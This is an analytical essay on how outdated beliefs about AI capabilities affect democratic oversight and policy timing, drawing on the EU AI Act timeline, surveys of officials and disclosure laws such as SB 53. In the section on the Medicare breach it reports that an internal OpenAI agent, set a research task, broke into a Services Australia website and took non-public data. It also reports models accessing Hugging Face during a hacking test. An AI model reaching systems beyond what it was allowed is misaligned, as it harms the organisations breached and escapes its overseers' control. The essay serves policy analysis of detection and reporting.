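The demonstration should name the exact model, the date, the settings, the tools it could use and any human help it received. It should also state which subscription includes the model, or that the public cannot use it. Otherwise, a viewer may try the same task with a free model, see it fail and conclude that the demonstration was fake. Running last year's model on the same tasks would especially help people with an old picture of AI, because they could recognise the system they remember and see what has changed.

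Researchers could test whether showing people a full set of an AI system's attempts corrects their beliefs better than ordinary publicity does. They could randomly assign people to see the full set, the company's best clips, a collection of funny failures or a single success rate, then ask everyone to estimate the chance that the same system will succeed at each of 20 new tasks. They could use Brier scores to compare the accuracy of each group's estimates, and ask separate questions about worry and policy views. Repeating the test six months later with a newer model would show whether people had updated their estimates or were still basing them on the older system.

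## Effects on democratic oversight and the timing of policy

Correcting people's beliefs about AI often leaves their policy views unchanged, so outdated beliefs do not necessarily lead to bad laws. Voters' outdated beliefs make laws worse only if they affect what voters ask for and politicians act on it. Officials may also have outdated beliefs. Even officials who understand AI well can act late, because a developer has not told them what its systems did or because a law takes years to write.

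### What voters ask for

In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed that voters respond to policy as a thermostat responds to heat:

demand for more policy = preferred level − current level

When the government moves closer to what voters want, they stop asking for more. Wlezien found this pattern in US opinion on defence and on a group of social programmes, where support for further spending increases fell after spending rose.

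Voters' demand for AI regulation depends on the gap between how strict they want the rules to be and how strict they think the rules already are. How strict they want the rules to be depends partly on what they think AI can do. Suppose a well-informed voter wants rules of strictness 8 on a ten-point scale, and the real rules stand at 5. She asks for 3 points more. A voter with an outdated picture of AI might want only 7. If he knows the rules stand at 5, he asks for 2 points more. But if he thinks they stand at 3, he asks for 4, which is more than the well-informed voter asks for. Outdated beliefs about AI can therefore lower demand for regulation, but underestimating the existing rules can raise it again.

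Some evidence suggests that people think this way about AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. This fits the thermostat model, but the interviews spanned only three days, so they cannot show that demand falls once a law passes. Wanting strict rules may also lead people to call the planned ones too weak.

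The model also holds only if politicians respond to public opinion. In later work, Wlezien and Stuart Soroka found that governments follow opinion more closely on issues that matter more to voters. If most people want AI regulation but rarely think about it, governments may therefore do little to regulate AI.

### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that would exist even if everyone were well informed. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 2023, rules for AI agents would have disrupted few companies, but legislators would have had to guess what to forbid. By late 2026 legislators knew much more, but some companies had rebuilt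 their work around agents.

Outdated beliefs worsen the Collingridge dilemma, because someone who thinks an AI capability is years away will wait through the period when it is easy to control. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse, which helps both people who overrate a technology and people who underrate it.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why laws often come in bursts. Kingdon argued that governments act when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable. He called this moment a policy window, and it usually closes soon. If he is right, governments could pass no AI laws for years while the technology steadily improves, then pass several after one visible event. The average voter's beliefs about AI would then matter less than whether someone had a workable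 proposal ready.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test because each stage has a date. The table uses dates from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, and adds the political agreement and the release of ChatGPT.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, with no chapter on general-purpose models |
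| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act, including rules for general-purpose models |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
| August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and enforcement starts |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses apply |
| August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers |

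The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for, such as hiring staff or scoring loan applications. A general-purpose model has many uses, so it does not fit easily into such a list. Regulating uses instead of models was still a defensible choice, and not simply a result of the drafters overlooking the most capable models. OpenAI had built GPT-3 by mid-2020, but only selected developers could use it.

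The release of ChatGPT probably strengthened a change in the EU's rules that specialists had already begun. National governments had been drafting provisions on general-purpose AI since late 2021, and they adopted their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, which was too soon for them to have written it in response. The European Parliament's tougher duties for what it called foundation models came in June 2023, when millions of people were using one.

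Once legislators had noticed, they moved fairly fast, agreeing on rules for general-purpose models about 12 months after the release of ChatGPT. Another 32 months passed before the Commission could enforce them. Most of the delay came from procedure, and a better-informed public would not obviously have shortened it. If the length of task AI could do doubled every seven months, it would have grown about 170-fold in the 52 months between the proposal and the date when those rules first applied.

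The original Act would have applied its rules for high-risk uses in August 2026 and its rules for products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first by 16 months and the second by 12. European Parliament Research dates the law's adoption to 29 May 2026, while *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) places the Parliament's vote in June.

A shortage of technical standards was one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked two standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. It recommends a voluntary code of practice instead, but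 following the code does not give a company the same legal presumption.

The Omnibus relaxed the law, but Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that it also added limits on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Legislators thus responded to a harm they could see while postponing rules that needed years of preparation.

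In late 2026 the Act is therefore strictest on general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal barely addressed. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million if they obstruct or mislead investigators, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*. The rules for high-risk uses, which were central to the original proposal, will not apply for another year.

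### What officials believe

Outdated public beliefs would matter less if officials knew much more about AI than voters do. The best survey evidence on this comes from local government in the US. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release.

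| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

An 18-point rise in support is far too large to be chance in samples of this size. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other events that year may have contributed. Members of Congress also proposed more bills about AI, up from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, but only 14 became law.

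Across the two surveys, 52% of the officials said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would feel adequately informed. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, though cities including Boston were already writing rules for their own use of AI.

The local officials surveyed felt uninformed about AI, but that does not show that their beliefs were out of date. The survey asked about AI's effects over the coming decades, not what AI could do at the time. The officials' lack of confidence could be a good sign, since people who claim expertise in AI often do badly when tested. The answers are also more than three years old, and local officials do not write the rules for frontier models.

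National security agencies seem to have lagged less. In mid-2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months instead of years, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks*. An advisory under Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework described frontier AI as an expected "step change in capability" that would make old weaknesses more dangerous.

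iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the same advisory told Australian agencies they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should instead fix long-neglected security basics. Officials can consistently hold both views, because an attacker who uses a new model may still get in through an old vulnerability.

### The Medicare breach

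Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had given the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, the ordinary task of researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from another government body, the agent turned to the Medicare site, which belongs to Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

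The government found out about the breach almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
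| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, Services Australia |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then sent an email to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Well over half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach.

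Meanwhile the government was making AI policy. On 15 July, 26 days after the breach, the prime minister gave a speech on AI at the University of Sydney (Albanese 2026, *AI in Australia's interests*). Medical Republic's *AI leadership late, but welcome, says healthcare expert* quotes him as saying that whether AI would transform the economy was no longer in question. MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026) reports that on 25 August he told business leaders he wanted to attract investment in frontier AI and would set up a single national framework for it. By then OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 13 days.

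Government experts already knew that AI models could breach outside systems during a test. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, commented on a case in which OpenAI's models had accessed Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI learned of the breach a week late, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Insurance Business reports that Anthropic found similar incidents of its own only when its staff reviewed more than 140,000 test runs by hand.

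The Medicare case is poor evidence that outdated beliefs about AI delay policy, because officials had a fair idea of what agents could do. They did not know what one had done to them, and more experience with public chatbots would not have helped, because no outsider could use that agent.

Outdated assumptions slowed the government's response once the email had arrived. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the official review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that procedures for handling cyber incidents worked well for malicious attacks but gave staff no way to recognise a new kind of incident. Staff correctly treated the email as a technical fault to check and repair, but nobody considered early on what it meant for AI policy.

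The breach opened a policy window of the kind Kingdon described. In September the prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026)). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and in October admitted under questioning by a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)).

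On 10 November, about seven weeks after the breach became public, the government announced its plans. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not allow independent checks of their models or do not report cyber incidents quickly. Ministers also accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps against harm by its models.

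Australia was already working on national AI standards before anyone in government knew that an OpenAI bot had breached a health system, so the breach did not change the direction of policy. It did give ministers reasons for particular rules and made those rules more urgent. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the new laws were expected to begin in 2027.

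### Direction, priority and content

The strongest reason to doubt that the lag harms policy is that most people already want AI regulation. If they want it while underrating AI, correcting their beliefs may only enlarge that majority. In the quiz described earlier, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, but those who knew least also favoured it.

The survey of local officials supports this doubt only in part. A majority of all officials wanted regulation before ChatGPT existed, but among Republicans, support grew from a minority to a majority within a year. A shift like that can decide whether a bill passes in a divided legislature. The officials may have changed their minds because they saw what AI could do, or because AI was suddenly in the news.

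The lag probably matters more for how high a priority voters give AI than for whether they support regulating it. At the end of 2025, only 0.6% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, according to the figures Epoch AI used to score its forecasting survey. In a district of 100,000 voters, that is 600 people. A politician who ignores them loses little, even if 70,000 others would tell a pollster they want regulation. The three-country experiment with political messages found a similar gap between wanting politicians to act and signing a petition.

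The ranking probably understates concern. People asked for the single most important problem can name only one, so someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment". The figure also predates the Medicare breach and the other events of 2026, so AI may rank higher now. If lag keeps AI's ranking low, the ranking should rise fastest among people who have recently seen the strongest systems at work. If it rises equally among people who have not, news coverage or job worries would be the more likely cause.

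Lag may also affect which rules people want. Someone who pictures AI as a 2023 chatbot will readily think of privacy and false information, but has little reason to ask who monitors AI agents inside a company. Among local officials, stricter data privacy rules had the most support, at 80%, which is consistent with this. But the officials could only respond to a list of policies that Hatz and colleagues chose in 2022. In the same survey, 72% supported regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, a goal so broad that whoever drafts the law would largely decide what it requires.

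### Laws for abilities that do not arrive

Legislators can also overrate AI. In 2018 the British Parliament passed a law on who pays when a self-driving car crashes, and told ministers to keep a list of the cars it covered. Six years later the list was still empty. The mistake did little harm, because the insurance rule has no effect until there are self-driving cars for it to cover.

Other early laws would have been expensive. Menon and Zhang showed some of their participants a forecast of widespread job losses by 2026. A government that believed this forecast and introduced a universal basic income would have spent a great deal to address mass unemployment that has not happened. Among local officials, 58% rejected a basic income, while 76% favoured retraining.

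Raposo objects to the AI Act for a different reason. She thinks it overregulates, with excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus allowed more time without fixing this. Her objection would apply even if AI had gained every ability legislators expected, because a law can be based on an accurate view of what AI can do and still impose more work than the risk justifies.

Suppose a dangerous ability has a 30% chance of arriving within a few years, and would cause 50 units of harm if no rule were in place. The expected harm from waiting is then 0.3 × 50 = 15 units. A rule that applies now would prevent all of that harm, but would cost companies 10 units whether or not the ability arrives. Acting early is better on average, though it will usually look like a waste afterwards, because there is a 70% chance that the ability won't arrive.

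There is a third choice, a rule that stays dormant until tests detect the ability. If it costs 2 units to prepare and 10 to apply, its average cost is 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5, which is the cheapest of the three. But tests can fail. If they miss the ability half the time, the average cost rises to

2 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50) = 11

which is slightly worse than applying the rule from the start. Whether governments can afford to wait depends heavily on how good their tests are.

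### Ways to shorten the delay

The four main remedies address different causes of delay. One is disclosure laws, which make companies report what they know. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

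Such a law would have removed only part of the delay in the Medicare breach. If the same 15-day limit had applied in Australia, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks sooner than it did. A three-day limit would have saved 26 of the 92 days. No deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI identified the breach. To shorten that period, companies would have to monitor their agents while they run.

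The definitions in reporting rules matter as much as the deadlines. SB 53 mostly reserves the term "critical safety incident" for cases that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, so the breach would probably not have counted. Australia had a similar gap, because Services Australia could not force other organisations to tell it about data breaches. The federal auditor had recommended new powers over incidents involving Medicare or welfare numbers (iTnews, *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). But the auditor had in mind companies that have such numbers stolen, and the powers would not clearly cover an AI developer whose own agent breaks in. PM&C therefore recommended considering a broader reporting duty, with a time limit, that would include AI systems that act against their developers'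 intentions.

Public testing institutes can correct officials' beliefs before anything goes wrong. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models independently. PM&C notes that developers have the clearest view of what their models can do, so what an institute can learn depends on its access to them. An institute also needs skilled staff, and the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan. Tests can also become too easy for the strongest agents, as METR's did. An institute that examines models just before release would have missed the Medicare agent, which was running inside OpenAI.

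Rules that depend on measured capability would save legislators from predicting dates. The thresholds in force are cruder. SB 53 and the AI Act both use the amount of computing that went into training, and the EU presumes a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ calculations. A company knows this number in advance and others can check it, but better training methods may let a smaller model do what once took a larger one. Capability is closer to what legislators care about but much harder to measure precisely. If a law had applied to models with time horizons above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it covered Claude Opus 4.6, because METR's range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A legislature could reduce the problem by applying the rule when the upper end of the range exceeds the threshold, but the rule would then cover some harmless models.

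Citizens' assemblies address the public's side of the delay. Organisers choose members by lot, give them time with experts who disagree, and ask for recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, with 60 people. Members can become well informed, but everyone else's beliefs stay as they were, and the method is slow. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens began work in October 2016, and the abortion referendum that followed took place 19 months later. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow to about 39 times its starting value in that period. An assembly on AI would do better to leave the facts about capability to testers who can update them and consider questions whose answers last longer, such as how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it.
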